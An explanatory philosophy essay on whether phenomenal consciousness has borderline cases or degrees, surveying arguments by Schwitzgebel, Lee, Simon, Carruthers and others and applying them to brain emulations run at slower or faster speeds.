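# Whether consciousness comes in degrees, and what that means for minds run at slower or faster speeds

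## What do "degrees of consciousness" and "running a mind slowly" mean?

A being is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. A woman reading in a café sees the page, hears the cups and is perhaps a little bored, and all of this feels some way to her. Nothing feels any way to the pavement outside. Sergent and de Vignemont (2026), in *Consciousness*, define consciousness as subjective experience, such as seeing the blue of the ocean or hearing seagulls. "Experience" is another word for phenomenal consciousness.

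Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether consciousness is all or nothing. On the binary view, a being is either conscious or not, and no conscious being is more conscious than another. On the graded view, some beings or states are more conscious than others. The debate is usually about animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. The question is stranger for minds that might one day run on computers, because a computer can run the same program quickly or slowly. If consciousness comes in degrees, a mind running at a thousandth of its usual speed might seem to have less of it.

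### Conscious creatures and conscious states

The word "conscious" applies both to creatures, such as a dog, and to their mental states, such as the dog's itch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) explains that a test the philosopher Thomas Nagel proposed in 1974 works for both. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Nagel's example was the bat, which senses the world by echoes in a way that humans cannot imagine from the inside. Likewise, a mental state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it.

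A conscious creature can have mental states that are not conscious. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, give the example of subliminal perception, in which someone's visual system detects something, such as a word, that she has no experience of seeing. So if we discover that some process in a mind happens without experience, that doesn't tell us whether the mind as a whole is conscious.

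Consciousness in Nagel's sense is easy to confuse with wakefulness. Rosenthal and Weisberg use "creature consciousness" for being awake and responsive to the senses, which is a different property. In *The Light & the Room*, the philosopher Andrew Lee points out that a person who is dreaming or paralysed may not be awake or responsive, but it may still feel like something to be her. Wakefulness obviously comes in degrees, so if "conscious" only meant "awake" there would be little to argue about. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains blog defending the binary view, concedes that a patient going under anaesthetic can be only partly awake, but replies that being partly awake is still definitely like something.

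### Three questions inside one

"Is consciousness binary or graded?" runs together three questions, and a person can answer them differently.

One concerns borderline cases, in which it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that a being has experiences. This is a claim about the being, not about what anyone knows. Doctors may be unable to tell whether a patient in a coma feels anything, even if there is a fact of the matter. With a heap of sand, there is sometimes no such fact. One grain is not a heap and ten thousand grains in a pile are, but for some numbers in between neither "yes" nor "no" is the right answer, even for someone who has counted every grain. It is hard to settle whether experience could be like that, because such a state seems impossible to imagine, yet a perfectly sharp line seems out of place in nature.

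Another question is whether one conscious being can be more conscious than another. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, takes this to mean having more of whatever consciousness is, not just having more intense or complicated experiences. Trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, Lee observes, but no tree is more of a tree than another. By the same reasoning, a toothache can be more intense than an itch without making the person who has it more conscious. Lee argues that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that most current theories imply that it does.

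The last question is how much experience there is. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list several ways the quantity of experience can vary. There can be more conscious subjects, one subject can have an experience many times, or an experience can last longer. They distinguish quantity from the quality of an experience, such as how strong a pleasure is or how much a subject takes in at once. Ten people watching a sunset have more experience between them than one person does, although none of the ten needs to be more conscious than the one. Someone who holds the binary view can accept this.

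Lee's essay uses the common metaphor of consciousness as a light that is on inside. If each mind is a lamp, consciousness has borderline cases when a lamp can be neither on nor off, and it comes in degrees when some lamps shine more brightly than others. The quantity of experience depends at least on how many minds are conscious and for how long.

Everyday properties show that borderline cases and degrees do not have to go together:

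| Property | Are there borderline cases? | Can one thing have more of it than another? |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | Yes | Yes |
| Alive | Yes (a virus) | No (a dog is no more alive than an oak) |
| Bent | No | Yes |
| Even, said of whole numbers | No | No |

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, the linguists Kennedy and McNally compare "bent" with "tall". How tall a person must be to count as tall depends on the comparison group, since someone tall for a child may be short for a basketball player. But any bend at all makes a rod bent, and one rod can still be more bent than another. On their account, "awake" works the same way. A baby with any wakefulness is awake, though it may be more awake now than it was a few minutes ago.

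(People do say "I'm not awake yet" over breakfast, and they call a rod straight when it is very slightly off. Kennedy and McNally suggest that such remarks can be strictly false and still close enough to the truth to be useful.)

Mass follows the same pattern as "bent". Lee notes that some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has mass at all is never a matter of degree. If consciousness is like this, it comes in degrees but has no borderline cases, and a creature with even the slightest feeling is definitely conscious. As Lee puts it, "even the dimmest light is determinately on." Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, argue that the word "conscious" sometimes behaves like "bent". This is evidence about the word, and grammar alone can't show that the property itself comes in degrees.

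The binary view denies both that there are borderline cases of consciousness and that consciousness comes in degrees. Someone who rejects the view may be rejecting only one of these denials. A person who says "consciousness is a matter of degree" could mean that a snail is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, or that it is definitely conscious but less so than a dog. These two claims would have different consequences for a mind that slows down.

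### The brain emulation

Nobody can turn down the speed of a human brain and leave everything else about it alone. A sedative makes a person sluggish, but it does so by changing what her brain does. Philosophers who want to isolate speed therefore use an imaginary case, the brain emulation, which is a computer program that reproduces the working of one particular brain. (The process of making one often goes by the name "uploading".)

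*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes how engineers might emulate a brain in software. They would first scan the brain in enough detail to capture its neurons, the connections between them and whatever else matters to how it works. This might involve preserving the brain and cutting it into thin slices, which would destroy it. They would then combine this map with a theory of how each type of neuron and connection behaves, and run the resulting model on a powerful computer. The model might live in a virtual world or control a robot body. If all went well, it would have the essential functions of the original brain.

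Moving a program to a slower machine is a useful case because the program can go through the same steps in the same order, with more clock time between them. Any difference in consciousness between the fast and slow runs would then have to come from the speed itself, or from how the mind fits with its surroundings if they keep their old pace.

All of this assumes that an emulation could be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suppose so for the sake of argument, while Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Other philosophers think that running a program is never enough for experience, so for them an emulation feels nothing at any speed. They could still ask what would happen if every process in a living brain slowed down together, because the puzzle about speed only requires a mind that is conscious at its normal speed.

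### The speed factor

Three quantities are enough to describe how fast a mind is running. Clock time, *t*, is time as an ordinary clock measures it. Subjective time, *s*, is how much of the mind's own activity has gone by, measured by how long that activity takes at the mind's normal speed. The speed factor, *r*, is the ratio of the two:

*r* = *s* / *t*

An emulation that runs at the same speed as the original brain has *r* = 1. If it takes ten minutes to go through one minute of the brain's activity, *r* is 1/10.

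| Speed factor *r* | Clock time needed for one subjective minute | Subjective time in one clock second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | about 16.7 hours | 1 millisecond |
| 1/10 | 10 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 | 1 minute | 1 second |
| 1000 | 0.06 seconds | about 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 seconds | about 11.6 days |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an emulation at *r* = 1000 watching through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug, then finishing the newspaper and sending a few emails while the mug falls. A fall from a table takes about 0.4 seconds, which is between six and seven subjective minutes at that speed. At *r* = 1/1000, the same fall lasts less than half a subjective millisecond, and the mug would break before the emulation could notice it slipping. A whole day would pass in under a minute and a half of subjective time.

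The clock used to define a mind's speed has to travel with the mind because, under the theory of relativity, clocks that move relative to each other can measure different amounts of time. An astronaut on a very fast ship may age less than her sister on Earth, but the ship's clock slows along with her brain, so her mind works as usual and her speed factor is still 1.

Also, *r* compares a mind with itself, so it can't be used to determine whether a mouse lives faster than a human. In *Sentience and clock speed*, a 2011 thread on a forum for utilitarians, the essayist Brian Tomasik wondered whether small animals might have a faster stream of experience than large ones. He later added figures from a theoretical model in which neurons fire an average of 6.18 times a second in a mouse and 1.68 times a second in a human, a ratio of about 3.7. But he also doubted whether the average firing rate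 is any guide to the pace of experience. His doubt is reasonable because mouse and human brains do different things, unlike an emulation run at two speeds, which does the same thing both times.

A change in speed is also different from time seeming to drag. An hour in a dull lecture may feel endless, but the listener's brain still gets through an hour's worth of activity, so *r* stays at 1. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the examples of a person who believes it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, and of stimulant drugs that may make thoughts race. They say such a drug probably does little to the speed of neurons' basic operations. More likely, it makes the brain switch quickly from one thought to the next and spend less time on each.

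The two can also diverge in the other direction. Suppose an emulation lives in a virtual world and the engineers slow both of them to *r* = 1/1000. The program goes through the same steps as before, including those that produce its judgments about time. If it used to say that lunch took half an hour, it will say so again, although lunch now lasts almost three weeks by the clock outside. Theories of felt duration differ on whether lunch would also *feel* half an hour long.

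### The tempting inference

Put the graded view next to the slowed emulation and an argument suggests itself:

1. Consciousness comes in degrees.
2. A mind at *r* = 1/1000 does a thousandth as much in each clock second as it did at normal speed.
3. So the slowed mind is less conscious than it was.
4. A less conscious being matters less, morally speaking.
5. So the slowed mind matters less than it did.

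A mind run slowly can seem less conscious because people who are drowsy or heavily sedated think less in a given minute, and many people would also describe them as less conscious. From outside, an emulation that needs most of a day to finish a minute's thinking looks like an extreme case of the same condition.

In the 2011 thread, Tomasik came close to the second step when he wrote, "If you're running slower, your brain can't do as much," but he did not go on to the third. The following year another contributor, Pablo Stafforini, proposed that a program contains the same quantity of pain at any speed, and that only the density of the experience changes, meaning how much of it occurs per unit of clock time. Tomasik agreed that if happiness takes an algorithm of twenty steps, those steps matter just as much whether a machine runs them quickly or slowly. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running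 the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. They state this without arguing for it, but if it is true, the third step is false.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. If a mind does less per second, that suggests it has less experience per second, which is a claim about quantity. A printer at half speed prints half as many pages an hour, but the ink on each page is just as dark. The third step needs an extra premise, that how conscious a mind is depends on how much it does in a given stretch of clock time. Some theory of consciousness might supply that premise. For example, if experience required signals in different parts of a brain to meet within a fixed number of milliseconds, slowing the brain enough could weaken experience or end it. But the idea that consciousness has degrees doesn't by itself imply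 the premise.

The fourth step assumes that moral status comes in degrees and follows the degree of consciousness. A being has moral status when others can owe it something for its own sake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention an alternative on which moral status has no degrees and beings differ only in what they have at stake. On that view, it is better to save a human than a bird because the human has a greater interest in going on living. A slowed emulation would then keep whatever status it had at full speed, and the dispute would be about its interests, such as how bad an hour of pain by the clock is when it contains less than four seconds of the emulation's own activity.

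## Can it be indeterminate whether a being is conscious?

Any woman alive today descends, through a line of hundreds of millions of mothers, from an animal with no nervous system. She is conscious, and that animal presumably wasn't. But no daughter in the line had a brain very different from her mother's, so it would be strange if one of them had experiences while her mother had none.

If this kind of puzzle were about a property like height, we could easily answer that some of the mothers were neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. Many philosophers think this answer can't work for consciousness, because they can't make sense of a case in between. Eric Schwitzgebel, who now defends borderline cases of consciousness, once couldn't either. In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, he wrote that he could picture a bottle hanging half out of a backpack, so that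 it is vague whether the bottle is in it, but he couldn't see how it could be vague whether a creature has experiences.

### The inconceivability argument

Try to imagine being a snail that is only borderline conscious. If you imagine a faint sense of damp, you have imagined a conscious snail. If you imagine a blank, you have imagined an unconscious one. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sums up the intuition before arguing against it: "A half-something is already a something." The argument for a sharp boundary goes like this:

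1. If there could be borderline cases of consciousness, we could conceive of one.
2. To conceive of one, we would have to imagine what it is like to be in that state.
3. But if we can imagine what a state is like, there is something it is like to be in it, so it is a definite case of experience.
4. So we can't conceive of a borderline case.
5. So there are no borderline cases.

If the argument is sound and the animal at the far end of the line felt nothing, then one of the mothers was the first to have an experience.

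Experiences can still be vague in other ways. You can imagine a speckled hen without imagining any particular number of speckles, and there may be no definite answer as to whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. But it is definitely like something to imagine the hen or to have the sensation.

Michael Antony, Jonathan Simon and Peter Carruthers all hold that experience is all or nothing, but they argue for this in different ways. Antony's argument is about our concepts and stays closest to the five steps. *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (Antony 2008) gives four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases of anything, and Antony argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, to conceive of a borderline case we must be able to picture a series in which some ingredient changes gradually, as the amount of hair does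 between a full head of hair and a bald one.

Baldness is vague because the amount of hair on a head can vary gradually, but Antony argues that nothing can play the same role for the concept of consciousness. Having a point of view can't, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of neurons can change gradually, but the concept is neutral about whether neurons have anything to do with consciousness. Someone who believes in immaterial souls uses the same concept as a neuroscientist. Antony concludes that the concept is sharp, though he allows that we might one day replace it with a vaguer one.

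In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon thinks that Antony's condition may be so strict that even "bald" would fail it. His own argument starts from the claim that whenever something is a borderline case of any vague word, some description of it shows a competent speaker why. If Al is five foot ten and the other men in the room are of ordinary European height, his height shows why he is a borderline case of "tall". Calling him "borderline tall" wouldn't count, because it doesn't show why he is a borderline case.

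Simon then appeals to zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically identical to us but with no experience. If we can conceive of zombies, then we can't infer from even a complete physical description of a creature that it has any experience. So we can't infer from the description that it is a borderline case either. Even if we had a list of every neuron and connection in one of the mothers near the middle of the line, we could still conceive of her feeling nothing.

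Simon also considers descriptions of supposed borderline cases that mention experience. Calling a being "borderline conscious" asserts that its case is borderline without showing how it could be. Saying that it is "either in pain or feeling nothing, and it is vague which" only moves the problem to the word "pain". A description of someone drifting off to sleep is compatible with a definite last moment of experience that nobody notices. Since he finds no description that works, Simon concludes that there are no borderline cases.

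Simon's argument only requires zombies to be conceivable. Many materialists, who think that consciousness is wholly physical, accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. This is a common reply to other arguments about zombies, but it doesn't help against Simon's.

Carruthers, in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, agrees that experience is all or nothing but doesn't conclude that there was a first conscious mother. He thinks a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for the person to report it, reason about it and reflect on it. In humans, he says, this broadcasting either happens or doesn't. Other animals have systems that resemble ours to varying degrees, and the way we apply the concept to ourselves doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough. So he holds that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious. In the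 comments under the post, he says the same of human infants and some adults with brain damage.

Carruthers's conclusion is hard to tell apart from the view he rejects, because if there is no fact of the matter about whether a monkey is conscious, the monkey seems to be a borderline case. He could reply that the monkey doesn't have anything to a partial degree, and that our concept of consciousness doesn't extend to it. Schwitzgebel compares two kinds of indeterminacy that match this difference. One is the vagueness of a word like "bald". The other comes from the philosopher David Papineau, who imagines a people with a word for whale oil who then encounter a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. Their use of the word may never have settled whether it covers the petroleum product.

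Eric Thomson, commenting on Carruthers's post, objected that a gap in our concepts shows at most that we can't know whether cats have experiences. Carruthers answered that this objection assumes experience is something more than the processes a scientist could describe. If it isn't, he thinks, then once we know how a cat's mind works there is nothing left to find out.

### Schwitzgebel's four options

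Schwitzgebel argues for borderline cases by eliminating the alternatives. He lists four options, which cover every possibility:

| Option | What it implies about the line of mothers |
|---|---|
| Nothing is conscious | Neither the woman nor any of her ancestors ever had an experience |
| Everything is conscious | All of them had experiences, including the animal with no nervous system |
| There is a sharp line | One of them was conscious although her mother was not |
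| There are borderline cases | For some of them, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that they had experiences |

(In an earlier version, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), the first option was that only humans are conscious. That wouldn't avoid the problem, because the human species also emerged gradually.)

Schwitzgebel finds the first two options hard to believe, but he admits that some surprising view of consciousness may be true. His better point is that these options may still leave us with the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. Even if every electron is conscious, we can ask whether every pair of electrons is a conscious being, or every scattered collection of particles in the universe. Anyone who says that some collections are conscious beings and others aren't has to say whether the line between them is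 sharp.

Philosophers who say that nothing is conscious usually mean that nothing has the mysterious, non-physical property that they think "consciousness" stands for. But people presumably have some ordinary psychological property when they see or feel pain that they lack in dreamless sleep. Schwitzgebel asks these philosophers to read "conscious" as a name for that property, in which case the question about the line between conscious and non-conscious beings still applies.

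His main argument against a sharp line is that most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain, but the number of systems and the length of time it is available can both vary. Other theories appeal to flexible learning or to a creature's representation of itself, which also come in degrees. If a being is conscious when it has enough of some graded feature, it is probably vague how much is enough.

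A sharp line could still exist if experience appeared suddenly, as ice does when water reaches its freezing point. But water takes time to freeze and passes through intermediate stages. Freezing also changes many of its properties together, such as whether it can hold up a coin or be cut into blocks. Schwitzgebel finds no such general change across the animal kingdom or during fetal development. The brain does change rapidly when people fall asleep, but people dream, so experience doesn't stop at that point. If experience appeared suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would be hard to see how it could make much difference to what anyone does.

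Perhaps the first experience was tiny. Schwitzgebel compares this idea to having a single penny, which is very little money but definitely more than none. The idea also fits Lee's comparison of consciousness with mass. But Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees anything consciously, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails, which also have fairly rich senses. If we keep looking for something simple enough, we may end up attributing experience to a thermostat, as the philosopher David Chalmers did.

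This objection is weaker than the one about sudden jumps. It assumes that an animal with rich senses would have rich experience if it had any. But humans process much sensory information without being conscious of it, as in subliminal perception. The first conscious mother might have had good eyes and ears but been conscious of almost nothing they detected. Schwitzgebel calls this sort of view odd, and perhaps it is, but he doesn't show that it is false.

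### Is it fair to ask what a borderline case is like?

Schwitzgebel disputes the second step of the inconceivability argument. By definition, a borderline state isn't determinately like anything, so when we try to imagine what it is like, we are looking for something that no borderline state has. He compares this to looking at a crowd through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. You wouldn't see any borderline cases, because the filter would remove them.

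A review of the philosopher Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds an explanation of why we fail to imagine borderline experiences. Thomas Nagel had suggested that we imagine an experience from the inside by putting ourselves in a state that resembles it. If so, anyone who managed to imagine a borderline experience would be in a state that was itself only borderline conscious, so it would be no surprise if she came away with nothing clear. We can also think about a borderline case from the outside, by describing a brain in which information is only fairly widely available. Such a description seems to leave something out, but the review suggests that this may be because we still treat consciousness as an extra non-physical ingredient. People once thought of life that way too, but now they readily call viruses borderline alive.

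The reply succeeds against the five-step argument. If we couldn't imagine a borderline experience from the inside even if such experiences existed, our failure to imagine one is no evidence that they don't. But the reply gives us no reason to believe that they do. Someone could use it to defend the claim that there are whole numbers between odd and even, by saying that we can't picture them because we only ever picture definite cases. Schwitzgebel accepts that a separate reason is needed, and his is that the brain processes underlying consciousness vary by degrees. If that reason is bad, explaining why we can't imagine a borderline case isn't enough to support his view.

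The comparison with colour is also limited. We can see that turquoise is between blue and green, but nobody can inspect a borderline experience in the same way. Schwitzgebel says the right theory of consciousness would help. Suppose we knew that a brain with a workspace of a certain size is definitely conscious and one with a much smaller workspace definitely isn't. If the theory implied no sudden change in between, we could identify the middle sizes as borderline cases and study them.

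Simon would object that this is a physical description, and he has argued that no physical description can show us that a case is borderline. His argument doesn't ask anyone to imagine a state from the inside, so objecting to that demand doesn't answer it. Schwitzgebel's other reply is that our trouble describing borderline cases may only reflect the limits of our concept of consciousness. In 1500, people could talk about gold and living things without understanding the boundaries of either category. They might have guessed that gold shades gradually into lead and that life has a sharp boundary, when roughly the opposite is true.

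Simon can answer that vagueness depends partly on how competent speakers ought to use a word, so a case is borderline only if some description could show them why. But he supports this claim with words like "tall" and "orange", for which such descriptions are easy to find, and he and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether it also holds for "conscious". Simon concedes that we may one day have new words that pick out borderline cases, and that even if "conscious" isn't vague, it might be indeterminate in some other way. So his argument doesn't rule out all of what Schwitzgebel might want.

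Another objection to borderline consciousness is that some bald men are closer to being borderline cases than others, whereas no conscious state seems closer than any other to being unconscious. Schwitzgebel answers that a truck and a bicycle are both clearly vehicles, and neither is closer to being a borderline case, yet borderline vehicles exist, such as a piece of cardboard used as a sled. He adds that some conscious states might be less conscious than others, which would make them closer to borderline.

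SelfAwarePatterns' *Borderline consciousness?* (2023), a blog post responding to the paper the week it appeared, illustrates the view with the sea slug and the lancelet, a small fish-like animal. In a comment on Carruthers's post, the same blogger compared asking whether an animal is conscious to asking whether it is intelligent. On this approach, it is better to ask what kind of consciousness the animal has, such as sensory or emotional. Schwitzgebel's reason for indeterminacy is different, since he thinks "conscious" names a single property with no sharp boundary. Asking about kinds of consciousness also leaves the puzzle in place, because we could still ask which of the mothers was the first to have sensory consciousness.

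Lee and Mankowitz (2026) compare "conscious" with "bent". Any bend at all makes a rod bent, so the comparison seems to support a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious beings. It does so only if there is always a fact about whether a creature has any experience at all, and Schwitzgebel claims that sometimes there is no such fact.

### What it costs to keep the line sharp

Anyone who still thinks borderline experience is impossible has to explain how a sharp property fits with a brain and an evolutionary history that change gradually. In *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), Antony argues that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then the common theories that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false. These theories include versions of dualism, the view that experience is non-physical, that link each experience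 to a complex brain state.

One way to keep a sharp line is to say that it exists but we can't know where it is. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think this about every vague word. On their view, some exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, and there was a first conscious mother, although nobody could identify her. But the view also implies that there was a first tall mother, so it makes consciousness no sharper than height. Schwitzgebel says that people who hold this view can restate his question as whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like a physics term with an obvious cut-off, and he would still answer "green".

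Someone might instead say that baldness really is vague and that only consciousness has a hidden sharp boundary. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Michael Tye, Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of Tye's book, show how a materialist could hold this view. An old hypothesis identifies consciousness with brain rhythms of roughly 40 cycles a second. A materialist could replace "roughly 40" with "between 39.12409825 and 40.185282624" and make the theory's other terms just as exact. Mendelovici and Bourget conclude that materialists don't have to accept borderline cases of consciousness.

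The problem is that a tiny physical difference would separate having experiences from having none. One mother's brain rhythm would fall just outside the range and her daughter's just inside it, and nothing would explain why that mattered so much. The materialist can say that the difference in experience is also tiny, because it is the same as the physical difference, and only seems large. Mendelovici and Bourget think that having to call this appearance an illusion is a significant drawback.

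In his 2021 book, which both reviews discuss, Tye holds that consciousness must be vague if it is physical, but also that we can't conceive of a borderline case. To resolve the conflict, he proposes that the basic particles of matter have a perfectly sharp property he calls consciousness*. It is a bare feeling with no content, so there is something it is like to be an electron, but nothing in particular. On his view, an animal is conscious when its particles pass this property on to brain states that represent the world and are ready to guide its behaviour. A rock has no such states, so the rock as a whole feels nothing. Mendelovici and Bourget explain that Tye accepts that ordinary consciousness is vague. He says it seems sharp only because we confuse it with consciousness*.

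On Tye's view, consciousness* was present all along the line of mothers, in the particles of the first animal as much as in the last woman. But at some point an animal's brain began to represent things in the right way, and Tye admits that when this happened can be vague. Both reviews object that the old problem then returns, because if it is vague whether a mother's brain is organised in the right way, it should also be vague whether her particles pass on their consciousness* to her. Tye asks us to believe that electrons feel something, and he still doesn't get a sharp line among animals. Schwitzgebel adds that the new property is unnecessary if the inconceivability argument fails.

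Philip Goff also accepts panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. According to Schwitzgebel, he prefers it to borderline experience, which he finds inconceivable. Goff argues that attending to an experience reveals its essential nature. He also holds that vagueness belongs to language, so that a word is vague when we could make it precise in several ways. We could define "bald" as having fewer than 10,000 hairs, or fewer than 10,001. If "conscious" were vague and we knew the nature of consciousness so well, we should be able to work out the word's possible precise meanings by thought alone.

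Schwitzgebel doubts this argument. Someone might know that gold is by nature the element with 79 protons and still not know whether to call an atom gold if one of its protons is held at an intermediate distance from the nucleus. The argument is even weaker if, as he believes, introspection gives us imperfect knowledge of experience.

On a panpsychist view, none of the mothers was the first to be conscious, because experience was there from the beginning. But this means accepting that electrons have experiences. Panpsychists also have to explain how the experiences of many particles make up the experience of one animal. If only some arrangements of particles are conscious beings in their own right, we can still ask which mother was the first whose particles were arranged that way.

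Gradually slowing down an emulation gives a similar series. Its speed could fall from full speed to 1/1000 of that in steps as small as we like, while the program performs the same operations at every speed. If the emulation is conscious at full speed but not at 1/1000, then either one tiny step ends its consciousness or there is a range of speeds at which it is indeterminate whether it is conscious. Neither follows if slowing down a mind makes no difference to whether it is conscious.

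## Can one conscious being be more conscious than another?

A dog hears the gate, smells the postman and runs barking down the hall. A snail under a flowerpot perhaps feels only damp. Even if the snail definitely does feel damp, so that neither animal is a borderline case of consciousness, many people would say that the dog is more conscious. Doctors similarly speak of a patient's "level of consciousness", as if coma, sedation and ordinary waking life were points on a single scale.

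Critics of the graded view reply that the dog is conscious of more things, or more awake, but that neither makes it more conscious. Some add that "more conscious than" doesn't make sense, or that no single scale can place both the dog and the snail. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee argues that the main objections to degrees fail. He then asks what a property would have to be like for having more of it to count as being more conscious.

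### Conscious of more, or more conscious?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016), says that a person is "always either conscious or not conscious". He thinks that how much she is conscious of can vary, as can what she does with her consciousness. On this approach, the family of a woman with a severe brain injury should ask whether she recognises their voices or hears only noises she can't understand, rather than how conscious she is. Answering that might take extra tests, such as brain imaging.

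Lee agrees that having richer experience isn't the same as being more conscious. This only blocks the argument that consciousness comes in degrees because some beings have richer experience than others. Consciousness could still come in degrees in some other way.

In Lee's essay, the lamp and the lit room stand for two things people can mean by "phenomenal consciousness". The lamp is *subjectivity*, whatever makes a being feel some way at all. The lit room is *phenomenal character*, the particular way it feels to be that being. A being has one if and only if it has the other, but they are different properties. Two people may be exactly alike in what makes each of them conscious, even though one is tasting coffee and the other has a headache.

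It is hard to see how phenomenal character could come in degrees. The way it feels to taste coffee isn't greater or smaller than the way it feels to have a headache. So Lee thinks it is natural to read the question of whether a dog is more conscious than a snail as a question about subjectivity. Hohwy points out that some people are conscious of more than others, but this leaves open whether subjectivity itself comes in degrees.

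Lee also says that subjectivity is an aspect of phenomenal character, as hue is an aspect of colour. Two cushions that differ in hue must differ in colour, though cushions of the same hue can also differ in colour if one is paler. It follows that if everything felt exactly the same to two beings, neither could be more conscious than the other.

If the dog is more conscious than the snail, that must make some difference to how things feel to the dog, beyond its sharper smells and stronger excitement. The critic can fairly ask what that difference is. Lee lists vividness, intensity and complexity as features that can vary without consciousness itself varying, so on that view the obvious answer, that everything is more vivid, doesn't work. A defender of degrees could say that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe the difference, just as someone who had spent her whole life in rooms lit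 to the same brightness might have no word for brightness. This might explain why we can't point to degrees of consciousness, but it isn't a reason to believe in them.

### Does "more conscious than" make sense?

Carruthers thinks the question about the dog and the snail is confused. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he holds that it makes no sense to call an animal's mental states phenomenally conscious to some degree. The objection is easier to see when you replace "conscious" with the phrase philosophers use to explain it. "There is something it is like to be a snail" is a normal sentence in philosophy, but "It is more like something to be a dog than to be a snail" hardly makes sense. If "conscious" means the same as the longer phrase, "more conscious" should make just as little sense.

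Lee and Mankowitz argue against this objection that the question does make sense. They call an adjective gradable if it allows expressions such as "more ... than" and "slightly" and stands for a property that comes in degrees. "Tall" is gradable, but "married" isn't, because a person can't be slightly married. On their account, "conscious" is sometimes gradable even when it means phenomenally conscious. They classify it as a *minimal-standard* adjective, the linguists' term for adjectives that work like "bent".

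Minimal-standard adjectives such as "bent" behave differently from words like "tall". If one rod is more bent than another, the first rod is bent. But a girl can be taller than her brother and still be very short.

If "conscious" works the same way, "The dog is more conscious than the snail" implies that the dog is conscious but leaves open whether the snail is. A slightly conscious patient is still conscious, and it would be a bad mistake to take "slightly conscious" to mean "not really conscious".

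Some researchers try to find out which creatures are more conscious than others, while some philosophers say there is nothing to find out. Lee and Mankowitz point out that each side must explain why competent speakers on the other side seem confused about the meaning of "conscious". Critics of degrees can say that the researchers are really thinking of wakefulness, or of how much a creature takes in. Defenders of degrees can say that the critics are thinking of phenomenal character. If "more conscious" had to mean that the way one animal feels is greater than the way another feels, the critics would be right to find it odd.

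Even if Lee and Mankowitz are right about the word "conscious", it doesn't follow that any creature is more conscious than another. "Lucky" is a gradable adjective, and a shopper can ask which of two charms is luckier, but neither charm has any luck in it. The way people talk might show that they believe in degrees of consciousness, but they could be wrong. They may also be using the word loosely. When a nurse says that a patient is more conscious today than yesterday, she may mean only that he opened his eyes and squeezed her hand.

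Grammar is also a poor guide to whether a property lacks degrees. A stone has more mass than a feather, even though "has mass" isn't a gradable expression and you can't say that the stone "very has mass" or "has mass more than" the feather. Similarly, "there is something it is like to be a snail" says that something exists, and "there is" doesn't combine well with "more" or "slightly", whatever the something is. This awkwardness therefore gives us little reason to think that consciousness has no degrees. Evidence from language can help to show that the researchers' question is meaningful, but answering it requires a theory of consciousness.

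### Sedation, dreams and the minimally conscious state

Even if the question makes sense, it may have no answer in many cases. Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016) that scientists should stop treating sleep, sedation and the effects of brain injury as higher and lower levels of one thing. They call these conditions global states of consciousness because each affects a person's whole experience, whereas an itch or the sight of a red cup is only one part of it.

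A patient in a minimally conscious state has a severe brain injury and shows slight but definite signs of awareness. She may follow a moving mirror with her eyes in the morning but not in the afternoon. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen think that no single amount of consciousness can describe her condition or explain how it differs from sedation or a dream, although the name suggests that she has the smallest possible amount.

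They propose that global states vary along several dimensions, which fall into two broad kinds. Some concern which contents can enter a person's experience. In one state someone might experience only simple features, such as a patch of colour or a sound, while in another she might also recognise the colour as her daughter's coat and the sound as her name. Others concern what a person can do with those contents, such as attend to them, remember them, reason about them or use them to decide how to act.

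A dreaming man may feel terrified as he flies over a city, but he can't answer a question, and he accepts without surprise that his dentist is also his late grandfather. A man lightly sedated at the dentist's notices little apart from the ceiling and a dull pressure in his jaw, but he can raise a hand when asked and knows roughly where he is. The dreamer has the richer experience but less control, so it isn't clear which man is at the higher level of consciousness. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen doubt that such states always have a definite order.

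They have a good case against the clinical habit of talking about levels. A doctor who records one number for "level of consciousness" may be combining wakefulness, understanding and the ability to move, so a patient who can't move may get a low number even if she understands every word. Their own proposal is less complete, since it is unclear how many dimensions consciousness has and how researchers should choose them.

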